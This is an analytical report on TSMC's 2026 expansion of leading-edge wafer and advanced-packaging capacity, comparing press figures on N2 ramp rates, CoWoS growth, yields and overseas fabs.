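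The list of wafer-fab phases in Tom's Hardware also supports this. It has 11 phases that TSMC was building, equipping or ramping up, including several started before 2025, whereas nine a year for two years would make 18. Packaging plants and conversions probably account for much of the difference.

A conversion may add less capacity than a new phase. TSMC is moving machines from N5, its 5-nanometre node, to N3, which can reuse 85% to 90% of them. This adds N3 capacity but removes N5 capacity. It's unclear whether TSMC counts these machine moves among the nine phases or only conversions of whole buildings. Either way, doubling the number of phases doesn't mean TSMC is adding wafer capacity twice as fast.

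According to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 25 projects under way, but in the call transcript on the same page he said nearly 20. The lower number fits his breakdown of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It covers everything under construction at one time, so it can't be compared with a rate of nine phases a year.

### Why some reports say "five new fabs"

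Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, said at the April symposium that five 2-nanometre fabs would ramp up in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware identifies the Hsinchu fabs as phases 1 and 2 of Fab 20 and the Kaohsiung fabs as phases 1 to 3 of Fab 22.

TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026) correctly describes the five fabs as entering the ramp to mass production. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) describes the same plan as "five new fabs in 2026". That makes it sound as if TSMC had cut its plan from nine fabs to five, or would build five from scratch in one year. However, the first Kaohsiung phase had already started volume production in late 2025.

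The five N2 phases are finished enough to process wafers, while the nine include plants that may not make anything for years. Subtracting the five from the nine doesn't give the number of packaging plants, because TSMC began building the N2 phases well before 2026.

With several phases starting at once, a contaminated machine in one won't stop all N2 production, and an earthquake near one city may spare the other. Tom's Hardware adds that engineers can learn faster with more production lines because they can copy a fix from one phase to the rest. TSMC says it transferred N2 between fabs 20% faster than N3, but doesn't say how long either transfer took.

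### First-year output 45% above N3's

董 (2026), in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*, reports Hou as saying that TSMC expects to make 45% more N2 wafers in the node's first year than it made N3 wafers in 2023. Tom's Hardware describes the 45% as an increase in "wafer-out capacity" and uses it to estimate monthly capacity at the end of 2026. It takes N3 capacity at the end of 2023, which earlier reports had put at around 60,000 wafers a month, adds 45% to get 87,000, and rounds that to 90,000.

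That estimate assumes capacity grows in the same pattern over the year in both ramps. A year's output depends on how early capacity becomes available as well as how much there is by December. Two of the three Kaohsiung phases were due to ramp only in the second half of 2026. If N2 capacity arrived later in the year than N3 capacity did in 2023, TSMC would need more than 87,000 wafers a month by December to make 45% more over the year.

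The 45% also doesn't measure the number of chips, because N2 wafers could carry larger chips than N3 wafers did or have a better yield.

### Growth of 70% a year to 2028

TSMC expects N2 and A16 capacity to grow at a compound rate of 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. There are two years of growth between those dates, so capacity would multiply by

1.70² ≈ 2.9

A figure of 4.9 would be wrong because it counts three years. A16 capacity belongs in the same total as N2 capacity because both use the same fabs. Adding a separate figure for A16 would count some machines twice.

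In October TSMC said its 2-nanometre capacity would more than double in 2027, Focus Taiwan reported. If the 2.9-fold rise by 2028 still held, growth would have to slow to less than 45% in 2028. But TSMC may have raised the whole plan, since Wei told analysts in July that the figure given at the symposium had increased.

The new figure may also measure capacity differently. According to 聯合新聞網, it compares the full-year totals for 2027 and 2026, and a node's capacity is very low at the start of its first full year. If capacity rose evenly from 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 100,000 at the end, then to 150,000 by the end of 2027, the monthly average would rise from 60,000 to 125,000. The annual total would more than double, although capacity would rise only 50% between the two Decembers. TSMC hasn't said whether the 70% compares annual totals or year-end levels, so the October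 statement doesn't prove that it has raised its target.

### The 25% figure for N3

董 reports that N3 capacity alone grows 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, while Tom's Hardware gives that rate for N3 and N5 combined. Five years of growth at 25% would multiply capacity by 3.05.

The combined version fits the other figures better. 董 reports estimates of 200,000 to 210,000 N3 wafers a month in 2027. Dividing by 3.05, the growth factor for five years at 25% a year, gives about 66,000 to 69,000 for 2022. But the reports that Tom's Hardware used put N3 capacity at only around 60,000 at the end of 2023. It must have been much lower in 2022, before N3's first full year of production. If those estimates are roughly right, N3 capacity alone has grown far faster than 25% a year.

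A combined figure also makes sense because TSMC converts N5 machines to N3. A growth rate for N3 alone would count the converted machines as new capacity, while conversion changes the combined total only by the net capacity it adds or removes.

TSMC is still adding N3 fabs in Taiwan and abroad, although it normally stops expanding a node once the planned capacity is built. Wei said in October that multi-year demand justified the exception. For now, N2 therefore adds to N3 capacity instead of replacing it. Expanding both nodes is more expensive, but it lets customers stay on a proven node while newer fabs fill up.

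### Outside estimates of wafers per month

TSMC's percentages become wafer numbers only when someone supplies a starting point, and the starting points come from the press and unnamed industry sources.

| Source | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | N2, end of 2026 | about 90,000 |
| 董 | N2, end of 2026 | 120,000 |
| 董 | N3, fourth quarter of 2026 | nearly 180,000 |
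| Sohail | One N2 plant, July 2026 | 20,000 |

The last row, from *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026), covers capacity that a plant had reportedly already reached. All the other rows are forward-looking.

董's N2 figure comes from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, which reported in September that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had increased their N2 reservations by 10% to 20%. Earlier estimates for the end of 2026 were 90,000 to 100,000. The report treats Hou's remarks as official support for the faster expansion, but Hou spoke in April and gave only percentages, so he can't have confirmed a September estimate of 120,000. The article also claims that TSMC would reach its 2027 capacity two years early, but reaching it at the end of 2026 would be at most one year early.

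If the 70% growth rate applied to year-end capacity, 90,000 wafers a month in 2026 would become 260,000 in 2028, and 120,000 would become nearly 350,000. The gap of almost 90,000 comes entirely from the disputed starting point and is about as large as the lower estimate for 2026. That is a good reason to quote TSMC's percentages and treat the wafer numbers as rough guesses.

### The ramp since May

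N2 entered volume production in late 2025 but brought in no wafer revenue until the second quarter of 2026, a normal delay because wafers take months to process. It accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue that quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC's inventory rose from 80 to 87 days in the second quarter, which the company attributed mainly to N2.

TSMC gives the percentages as shares of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and some other income, although Focus Taiwan describes them as shares of total sales. Wafer revenue was about 84% of total revenue in 2025. If that proportion held in 2026, N2 revenue rose from about $1 billion in the second quarter to $3.1 billion in the third.

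At an assumed price of $30,000 per wafer, $3.1 billion is about 105,000 wafers, or 35,000 a month. That is much less than the capacity estimates for December but consistent with them, because wafers sold in the third quarter entered the fabs months earlier, when fewer phases were running. The fourth-quarter share should be a better test of the ramp, though most wafers started in December won't bring in revenue until 2027.

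TSMC doesn't publish N2's yield, but says it is good and has improved faster than N3's did at the same stage. N2's yield could still have started lower than N3's, but the revenue figures make a serious yield problem unlikely. TSMC expected the N2 ramp to cut its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, and the third-quarter margin of 66.4% was slightly above the midpoint of its July forecast.

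Customers' designs are another sign of demand for the new fabs. Chang and Chao reported that by May, TSMC had received about 25 finished N2 designs and more than 70 further projects were in development. N2 had about four times as many new designs in its second year as N5 had at the same point, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026), and most of the increase came from AI and high-performance computing. But a finished design doesn't commit the customer to a particular number of wafers, and a phone processor may need far more wafers than a specialised server chip.

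A16 volume production is expected near the end of its planned window. In October 2025, Wei said it was on track for the second half of 2026. Reports in August 2026 put it in the fourth quarter, after TSMC had finished developing and verifying the process. In October, 聯合新聞網 described A16 as ready for production in the second half, with volume depending on customers' product cycles. At the end of November, IT之家 still expected volume production to start around the end of the year and the first chips to follow about a year later.

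TSMC therefore seems to have had A16 ready on target, but little time remained to start volume production on schedule. A short delay would matter less than it would for N2. Nvidia is reportedly the first A16 customer, for its Feynman GPUs, and the fabs can make N2 chips in the meantime. A16 chips will account for little of the 2026 capacity in the combined N2 and A16 figure.

### Intel and Samsung

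Intel's comparable process, 18A, already combines gate-all-around transistors with backside power, so TSMC isn't the first to offer both. TSMC's advantage is volume. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona at about 40,000 wafers a month when fully ramped, against 90,000 for TSMC's N2 at the end of 2026. Both numbers are outside estimates, and they compare one Intel fab at full capacity with five TSMC phases that are still increasing output. TSMC's lead should therefore grow unless Intel adds 18A capacity elsewhere.

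Samsung sold phones with its own 2-nanometre processor, the Exynos 2600, early in 2026, while Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max still used a 3-nanometre chip from TSMC, as VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026) notes. But in May, Chang and Chao cited reports that Samsung's 2-nanometre yield was only about 55%. Raising it to 70% would give Samsung 27% more working chips from the same wafers. Samsung has postponed its 1.4-nanometre process from 2027 to 2029, and analysts cited in International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (2026) think it wants to concentrate on 2-nanometre yield and capacity.

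## New capacity for advanced packaging

More wafers lead to more AI accelerators only if there is enough capacity to package the chips. On TSMC's July call, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. TSMC expects to have about 19 times as much CoWoS capacity in 2027 as in 2022. The number of finished packages will grow by much less, because each package is getting larger.

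### Why one accelerator needs several chips

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask, also called a reticle, onto a small part of the wafer, then moves to the next. The largest area it can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². This is the reticle limit, and an ordinary chip can't be larger. Packaging engineers also use the reticle as a unit of area, so a "5.5-reticle" package has an interposer of about 4,700 mm².

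Designers who want more computing power than fits on a chip printed in one exposure have to join several chips. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large GPU chips with eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

The limit will be stricter on ASML's High-NA machines, which print finer patterns but expose only half the usual area. Wei said in October that TSMC would adopt them in 2030 and move to 12-inch masks in 2031, 华尔街见闻 reported. Larger masks could restore the full exposure area.

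Large chips also have lower yields. If a wafer averages 0.1 randomly placed defects per square centimetre and a single defect ruins a chip, the chance that a chip of A cm² has no defects is e^(−0.1 × A). That is 45% for a chip of 8 cm² and 67% for one of 4 cm².

Cutting the large design in half reduces waste only if the manufacturer tests the halves before joining them. Without testing, the chance that both halves work is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, the same as for the single large chip. With testing, good halves are joined only to other good halves, and 67% of the silicon ends up in working products. Designers can also add spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so large chips waste less silicon than in this example. Blackwell's two chips are each close to the maximum size, so Nvidia evidently cared more about getting past the reticle limit than about yield.

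Memory is the other reason for joining chips. Each of Blackwell's HBM stacks has 1,024 data connections, so eight stacks need more than 8,000. The wires on a circuit board are too coarse to fit that many connections, and sending data farther uses more power. HBM therefore has to connect directly to the processor's silicon, as Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %* explains.

### How CoWoS assembly works

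The details vary between versions of CoWoS, but the main steps are as follows.

1. TSMC tests the processor chips and cuts them from their wafer. Memory makers supply finished HBM stacks.
2. TSMC makes interposers on another wafer. Fine wires run sideways through each interposer to link the chips, and copper columns run down towards its underside.
3. A machine places the processors and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer. Heat melts thousands of tiny solder bumps, which join the chips to the wiring.
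4. Resin fills the gaps between the bumps, and a moulding compound holds the chips in place.
5. Machines grind the back of the interposer wafer until the copper columns are exposed, then add larger solder bumps.
6. A saw cuts the wafer into modules.
7. Each module goes onto its substrate.
8. A lid goes on top to carry away heat, and the finished package goes through its final tests.

Blackwell uses a version called CoWoS-L, which replaces the solid silicon interposer with small silicon bridges inside a moulded layer, because very large pieces of silicon are expensive and fragile.

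Testing has also become a bottleneck. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and their successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Wei said in July that testers were in short supply and that TSMC had to spend more on them.

### How SoIC differs

CoWoS places chips side by side, while SoIC (System on Integrated Chips) stacks them and joins them without solder. Machines polish the two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and press them together so that the insulating layers stick. Heat then makes the copper pads on both sides expand and fuse.

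Pads can sit much closer together than solder bumps. TrendForce reports spacing of 6 micrometres for the current generation and 4.5 for the planned A14 version. The number of connections per area rises with the square of the change in spacing:

(6 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 1.8

That matches TSMC's statement that A14 stacks, due in 2029, will have 1.8 times the connection density of N2 stacks. TrendForce reports a claim that SoIC has 56 times the density of 2015-era CoWoS and five times its energy efficiency. With SoIC connections 6 micrometres apart, a 56-fold gain implies the CoWoS bumps were about 45 micrometres apart.

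The main drawback of SoIC is heat, which has to escape from one chip through another. SoIC also doesn't replace CoWoS, because a stack of processors still needs HBM beside it. A designer can put an SoIC stack on a CoWoS interposer in place of a single processor chip.

### CoWoS grows 80% a year and SoIC 90%

The Taipei Times reported that CoWoS capacity would grow 90% a year from 2022 to 2027. Chang and Chao gave "more than 80 percent" for CoWoS and SoIC together, and Lee gave more than 80% for CoWoS. The difference is large after five years:

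1.80⁵ ≈ 18.9

1.90⁵ ≈ 24.8

Tom's Hardware resolves the conflict by giving separate rates from TSMC's presentation, 80% for CoWoS and 90% for SoIC. The Taipei Times most likely reported SoIC's rate as CoWoS's. Chang and Chao's wording is imprecise but correct, because both rates are at least about 80%.

The wafer counts in the table are third-party estimates. Tom's Hardware took the first pair from TrendForce. The second pair comes from Taiwan's *China Times*, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026).

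| Estimate of CoWoS wafers per month | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | over 106,000 | 227,000 | 114% |
| *China Times* | over 130,000 | over 200,000 | 54% |

*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) supports the lower figure for 2027, 200,000 wafers a month. Dividing the 2027 range of 200,000 to 227,000 by 18.9 gives 11,000 to 12,000 wafers a month in 2022, so the growth rate is high in large part because the starting point was small.

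SoIC capacity started even smaller. Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, reports that one packaging site could approach 10,000 SoIC wafers a month and another might add 12,000. Even with both, SoIC capacity would be about a tenth of CoWoS capacity in 2027.

Packaging is much cheaper to expand than wafer production. TSMC plans to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. Packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected that share to be in the low teens in 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

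### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

TSMC plans to make its packages much larger by the end of the decade. The areas below assume 858 mm² per reticle.

| Production | Package | Size in reticles | HBM stacks | Interposer or system area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | CoWoS | 5.5 | 12 | 4,700 mm² |
| 2028 | CoWoS | 14 | 20 | 12,000 mm² |
| 2029 | CoWoS | over 14 | 24 | over 12,000 mm² |
| 2029 | System-on-Wafer (SoW-X) | over 40 | 64 | over 34,000 mm² |

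The Taipei Times gives 14 reticles and 24 stacks for 2029, which seems to merge the 2028 and 2029 versions. Wei also mentioned a nine-reticle package in October, an intermediate step that TSMC's April announcement did not include.

The 14-reticle package can hold about 10 large processor chips and its HBM. Its area is 2.5 times that of the 2026 version, but it holds only 1.7 times as many HBM stacks, so most of the extra space goes to computing.

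A wafer holds far fewer of the larger packages. If both kinds are square and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, it fits ten of the smaller packages, in rows of three, four and three, but only three of the larger ones, in rows of two and one.

| | 5.5 reticles | 14 reticles |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 69 mm | 110 mm |
| Packages per wafer | 10 | 3 |
| Share of the wafer's area used | 67% | 51% |
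| HBM stacks per wafer | 120 | 60 |
| Wafers needed for 1 million packages | 100,000 | 333,000 |

Large square packages waste more space around the edge of a round wafer, so the number that fit on each wafer falls by more than their larger area alone would explain. Real packages don't have to be square, and a better shape might allow one more to fit.

A 19-fold rise in wafer capacity would produce less than a 19-fold rise in accelerators because packages are getting larger. According to Nenni, interposers are growing from 3.3 reticles to more than 14 by 2029. If every package measured 3.3 reticles in 2022 and 5.5 in 2027, TSMC could make about 11 times as many packages, before counting the extra space that larger packages waste at the wafer's edge. But each package would do more computing. Nenni reports that the number of processor transistors in a package could rise up to 48-fold from 2024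 to 2029. The interposer grows about fourfold over that period, so most of the increase has to come from denser chips and stacking.

System-on-Wafer takes this furthest, with a single system filling much of a wafer. TrendForce reports that TSMC has made a logic-only version since 2024 and plans one with HBM for 2029. Capacity would drop to one package per wafer, but that package would hold slightly more HBM than three 14-reticle packages.

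TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel to waste less space at the edges. In July Wei said a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, apparently CoPoS, would take about another year to mature. Tom's Hardware places CoPoS in the 2030s, so it probably won't add much capacity before then.

### What the 98% yield covers

At the Hsinchu symposium, TSMC's Lipen Yuan said the yield of 5.5-reticle CoWoS had passed 98%. TSMC hasn't defined the figure, but it almost certainly measures only assembly and excludes processor chips that failed earlier tests. If so, about 98 of every 100 packages built from working chips work after assembly.

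IT之家's *台积电已量产 5 倍光罩尺寸先进封装且良率优异* (2026) cites an August report that several AI customers' products had yields steadily above 98%, with some reaching 99%. The high yields therefore don't seem limited to one easy product.

Assembly yield matters because a failure at this stage can waste every chip in the package. If an accelerator has $10,000 of manufacturing and memory costs, failures add about $200 to the cost of each good package at a 98% yield and about $1,100 at a 90% yield.

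It will be harder to keep the yield at 98% as packages grow. If a current package has 16 chips and HBM stacks, and the 2028 version has 30, the same failure rate per part would reduce the yield to about 96%:

0.98^(30 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.96

Larger packages also bend more when heated, because silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts.

### Optical links

COUPE, TSMC's Compact Universal Photonic Engine, converts electrical signals to light so that data can leave the package through optical fibre. Copper wires lose more of the signal as speed and distance increase, a growing problem when thousands of accelerators work together. Wei said in July that production of COUPE had started.

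According to TSMC's press release, putting COUPE inside the package doubles power efficiency and cuts latency tenfold compared with a pluggable version on the circuit board. TrendForce cites a fourfold efficiency gain over copper, and Nenni cites a gain of up to tenfold. These figures probably use different baselines and degrees of integration, so they don't necessarily conflict.

### Outside packagers and Intel

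Specialist companies such as Amkor and Taiwan's SPIL also assemble and test chips, so TSMC doesn't have to build all the packaging capacity its customers need. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's partners were expanding.

Nvidia is paying for part of that expansion. It has committed nearly $3 billion to Amkor, covering plants in Arizona and South Korea, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). At SPIL, Nvidia's money will fund new lines for solder bumps, interposers, assembly and testing, with the full dedicated capacity due by mid-2029. Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also reserved substrates and testing. These deals increase supply, but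 smaller chip designers may not benefit much if Nvidia has reserved the new lines.

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will make CoWoS interposers for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract. It expects to ramp up production in the first half of 2028, so the contract won't ease the shortage in 2026.

Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. In May, Chang and Chao cited reports that its yield was about 90%, which would mean five times as many failures as at TSMC. In July, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said EMIB-T was meeting its yield targets and that Intel was preparing for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

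Wei welcomed the competition because Intel can package processors that TSMC has made, and TSMC earns most of its money from wafers. In October, an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who couldn't get enough capacity from Intel, and Wei indicated that it would. That help might be slow, since TSMC's lines are full and a package designed for EMIB-T would need changes.

### Wafers, packaging or HBM

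An accelerator maker can ship only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows. Suppose a company has enough wafers each month for 100,000 accelerators, enough HBM for 95,000 and enough packaging for 90,000. It can make 90,000, and 20% more packaging would raise that only to 95,000, because HBM would become the limit. Companies with different supplies can therefore report different bottlenecks and all be correct.

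In July, a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting at least some of TSMC's customers. Wei said Intel's extra capacity would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if those customers could get more wafers than they could package. But on the same call, an analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and finer wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei called the gap "very big" but didn't give a number.

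In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3nm wafers, 2nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were in short supply. By early December, Broadcom needed more wafers from TSMC, according to *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also listed packaging, optical components and circuit boards as constraints.

TSMC was reportedly considering raising 2027 prices by up to 20% for CoWoS and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers, far less than the rise in memory prices. But Wei said in July that TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive it. TSMC rations its capacity instead, so its prices can rise modestly even when the shortage is severe.

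The case for HBM is that all three large memory makers expect long shortages. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) calls the GPU shortage fundamentally a memory problem, but it is mostly about consumer graphics cards. Memory makers are also prioritizing HBM. A Samsung executive expected HBM's share of DRAM production to rise from 20% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, so phones and PCs are likely to run short of memory before accelerators do.

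Advanced wafers were probably the tightest limit overall in late 2026, with packaging close behind. Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production. Chen reported in July that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, whereas a new wafer fab takes years. Outside companies can also do some of the packaging. HBM could become the main limit later, since Micron's chief executive expects memory supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

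## Factories in Taiwan, the United States, Japan and Germany

TSMC is putting most of its new capacity for AI chips in Taiwan, where it also has all 11 of its advanced packaging plants. Its overseas fabs serve a wider mix of customers. The Arizona fabs and the second fab in Japan are for advanced chips. The German fab and the first Japanese one are for older kinds of chips used in cars, cameras and factory equipment.

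The table updates the plans that Lee reported in May 2026, using TSMC's later earnings calls and Tom's Hardware's list of fabs.

| Site | Node | Latest status in 2026 | Demand it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, fab 1 | N4 | Producing since late 2024 | AI, phones, PCs |
| Arizona, fab 2 | N3 | Building complete, production due in Q3 2027 | AI, phones, PCs |
| Arizona, fabs 3 and 4 | N2 and A16 | Fab 3 under construction, fab 4 due to start in 2026 | AI, phones, PCs |
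| Arizona, packaging plant | – | Due to start in 2026 | AI |
| Kumamoto, Japan, fab 1 | 28 and 22 nm | Producing since late 2024 | Image sensors and other specialised chips |
| Kumamoto, fab 2 | N3 | Production due in 2028 | AI, Japanese chip designers |
| Dresden, Germany | 28 and 22 nm, then 16 and 12 nm | Under construction | Cars, industry |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 and A16 | Producing and expanding | AI, phones, PCs |
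| Tainan, Taiwan | N5 and N3 | Producing, with new N3 fabs due in early 2027 and early 2028 | AI, phones, PCs |
| Taichung, Taiwan | A14, A13 and A12 | Under construction | AI, phones, PCs |

Six overseas plants in the table are not yet producing, which fits Wei's October count of five or six under way abroad. TSMC also has older fabs in China and Washington State, but they contribute little to this expansion.

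### Arizona

In May, TSMC expected Arizona's output in 2026 to be 1.8 times that of 2025, with yields comparable to Taiwan's. All of this output comes from one fab, which uses N4, a refined 5-nanometre process that TSMC had already run in Taiwan for years. The yields show that Arizona can match Taiwan on an established process, but not that it could start up a new one as quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a version of N4, so the fab can still serve AI demand.

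By October 2026, TSMC was moving machines into the second fab, as planned for the second half of the year. It also narrowed its target for starting production from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year, according to the call transcript in 华尔街见闻.

The fourth fab and the packaging plant are less certain. TSMC was applying for permits for both in January, and in May it expected work to begin that year. Tom's Hardware already listed the fourth fab as under construction in its account of the spring symposium, but Wei's prepared remarks in October didn't mention either project.

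In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion, more than four times its capital budget for 2026. Most of its current projects are in Taiwan, so it is unlikely to finish the whole Arizona plan by 2030. It does have the space, because it completed the purchase of a second large piece of land in Arizona in January.

### The proposal for Texas

TSMC is interested in Texas but has not decided to build there. Wei confirmed in October that he had sent a team to evaluate the state. TSMC staff told 聯合新聞網 that the company can build its Arizona fabs only in stages, so it would need another large site if American demand kept growing. They did not rule out other locations.

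According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary has applied for a limit on school property taxes, worth about $354 million, for a campus near College Station, Texas. Construction would start in 2027 and commercial production in 2031. The state comptroller has recommended approval, but the school district and the governor still have to agree. The application doesn't oblige TSMC to buy the land.

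According to an estimate in the article, 2-nanometre capacity of 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, the $22.6 billion budget would pay for capacity for about 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, none of which would help to meet demand in 2030.

TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project with Tesla and SpaceX. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab. Five days later, Musk said Terafab intended to run its own facilities, Observer reported. Musk aims for volume production in the second half of 2028 but says the schedule is very uncertain. A new fab needs a year or two to ramp up production, so Terafab is unlikely to add much supply before 2030.

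### Japan and Germany

TSMC's first Kumamoto fab makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, and the company is adding capacity there for camera image sensors. Its Dresden fab will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, starting with the same two processes and later adding 16- and 12-nanometre ones. TSMC said in January that construction in Dresden was on schedule and that the increase in production would depend on customers' needs and market conditions. In his prepared remarks in October, Wei gave dates for the new 3-nanometre fabs but didn't mention Dresden.

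These two fabs mainly serve the smaller markets in Zhang's forecast, automotive chips and the Internet of Things, though image sensors also go into phones. The fabs have some indirect link to AI, because servers need power-management chips, which foundries usually make on older nodes. But TSMC intends the Dresden fab for carmakers and industry, and in July Wei said demand for mature nodes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power management and image sensors. TSMC has set aside about 10% of its 2026 capital budget for specialty technologies, compared with 70% to 80% for advanced nodes.

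The second Kumamoto fab is part of the AI expansion. TSMC originally planned it for 7-nanometre-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but in April named it as one of three new 3-nanometre fabs that would help meet demand from AI. The 3-nanometre process is also used to make chips for phones and cars, and the base chips at the bottom of HBM stacks.

Tom's Hardware described construction of this fab as stalled, but TSMC said in October that it was on track for 2028. Both could be right, because in January TSMC had started construction but hadn't settled on a node, so it may have paused while it redesigned the building. In July Wei said TSMC was trying to bring up the new fab in Japan as fast as possible.

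### Concentration within Taiwan

TSMC makes its newest chips at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. It is building another site in Taichung for A14 and later nodes, with room for at least four phases.

Production on the current high-volume nodes is more concentrated, with much of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity at one site in Tainan. Tom's Hardware counts four phases there for each node. The two nodes made up 61% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC is adding two more 3-nanometre fabs in the same city.

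TSMC also depends on Tainan for packaging. It converted a former display factory there into a packaging plant, and Tom's Hardware expects the plant's CoWoS capacity to pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. That would be roughly a third of outside estimates of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity. A long power cut or a strong earthquake in Tainan could therefore stop a large part of the world's AI accelerator supply, even if every other TSMC site kept running.

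### How much leading-edge capacity will stay in Taiwan

TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once the cluster of fabs there is complete. It has announced no other overseas site that would make such chips by 2030, so about 70% would stay in Taiwan. In January, an analyst asked when Arizona would reach that share. Wei didn't give a date, but said TSMC was adding most of its capacity in Taiwan.

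Taiwan's share in 2030 should be higher than 70%, because the Arizona cluster will probably be incomplete then. If TSMC starts building the fourth Arizona fab in late 2026, that fab may not reach full production until 2031. Most fabs from the July investment would come even later.

Taiwan could have seven to ten fab phases for 2-nanometre and newer chips by 2030: two in Hsinchu, four in Kaohsiung and one to four in Taichung. Arizona could have one or two. Both counts are rough estimates.

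| Capacity in 2030 | Phases in Taiwan | Phases abroad | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm and newer | 7–10 | 1–2 | 78–91% |
| 3 nm | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Both | 13–16 | 3–4 | 76–84% |

The estimate treats all phases as equal in size and leaves out the 5-nanometre machines that TSMC is converting to 3-nanometre production in Taiwan. Including them would raise Taiwan's share. Taiwan will probably still have about 80% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2030. For A14 alone, the share could be close to 100%, because TSMC normally starts a new node near its research centre in Taiwan.

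For advanced logic chips, TSMC's construction plans don't support President Donald Trump's claim, made at a rally in Arizona on 14 October, that the United States would soon be able to make half the world's chips. Less than a third of the plants TSMC is building are overseas, and only some of those are in the United States.

### What overseas fabs do to margins

TSMC expects overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years of their expansion and by 3 to 4 points later. So far the effect has been smaller. In October 2025 the company lowered its estimate for that year from 2–3 points to 1–2 (Fintool, 2025). In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, put the effect for 2026 at close to 2 points, thanks to the company's larger scale and cost savings. He still expected 3 to 4 points in the following years, as more American fabs ramp up production.

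Two percentage points of gross margin equal $3.5 billion in gross profit on 2026 sales of about $176 billion. Three to four points will equal $8 billion to $11 billion a year if sales reach TSMC's target of about $275 billion in 2029.

Overseas fabs can lower TSMC's gross margin more over time even as each becomes more efficient, because their share of revenue can also rise. As a hypothetical example, fabs that brought in 7% of revenue at a gross margin 30 points below Taiwan's would lower the company's margin by 2.1 points. If their share rose to 18% and the gap narrowed to 20 points, the reduction would grow to 3.6 points. Better results in Arizona therefore don't contradict Huang's forecast.

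Profit at TSMC's Arizona subsidiary fell 99% in one quarter of 2025, from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million), Taiwan News reported. The drop is a poor guide to long-term profitability because the company was preparing the second fab while only the first was generating sales.

TSMC as a whole can afford these costs. Its 66.4% gross margin in the third quarter already included the overseas fabs. If they reduced the margin by 4 percentage points instead of 2, it would be about 64%, still above TSMC's long-term target of 56% or more.

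### The US–Taiwan terms on chips

Taiwanese chip and technology companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States under an agreement of 15 January 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan sign agreement on trade investment* (2026). The investment covers semiconductors, energy and AI, so only part of it will go to chip plants. GHY's *U.S. and Taiwan Reach Trade Deal* (2026) adds that the agreement includes a further $250 billion in credit guarantees and caps the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.

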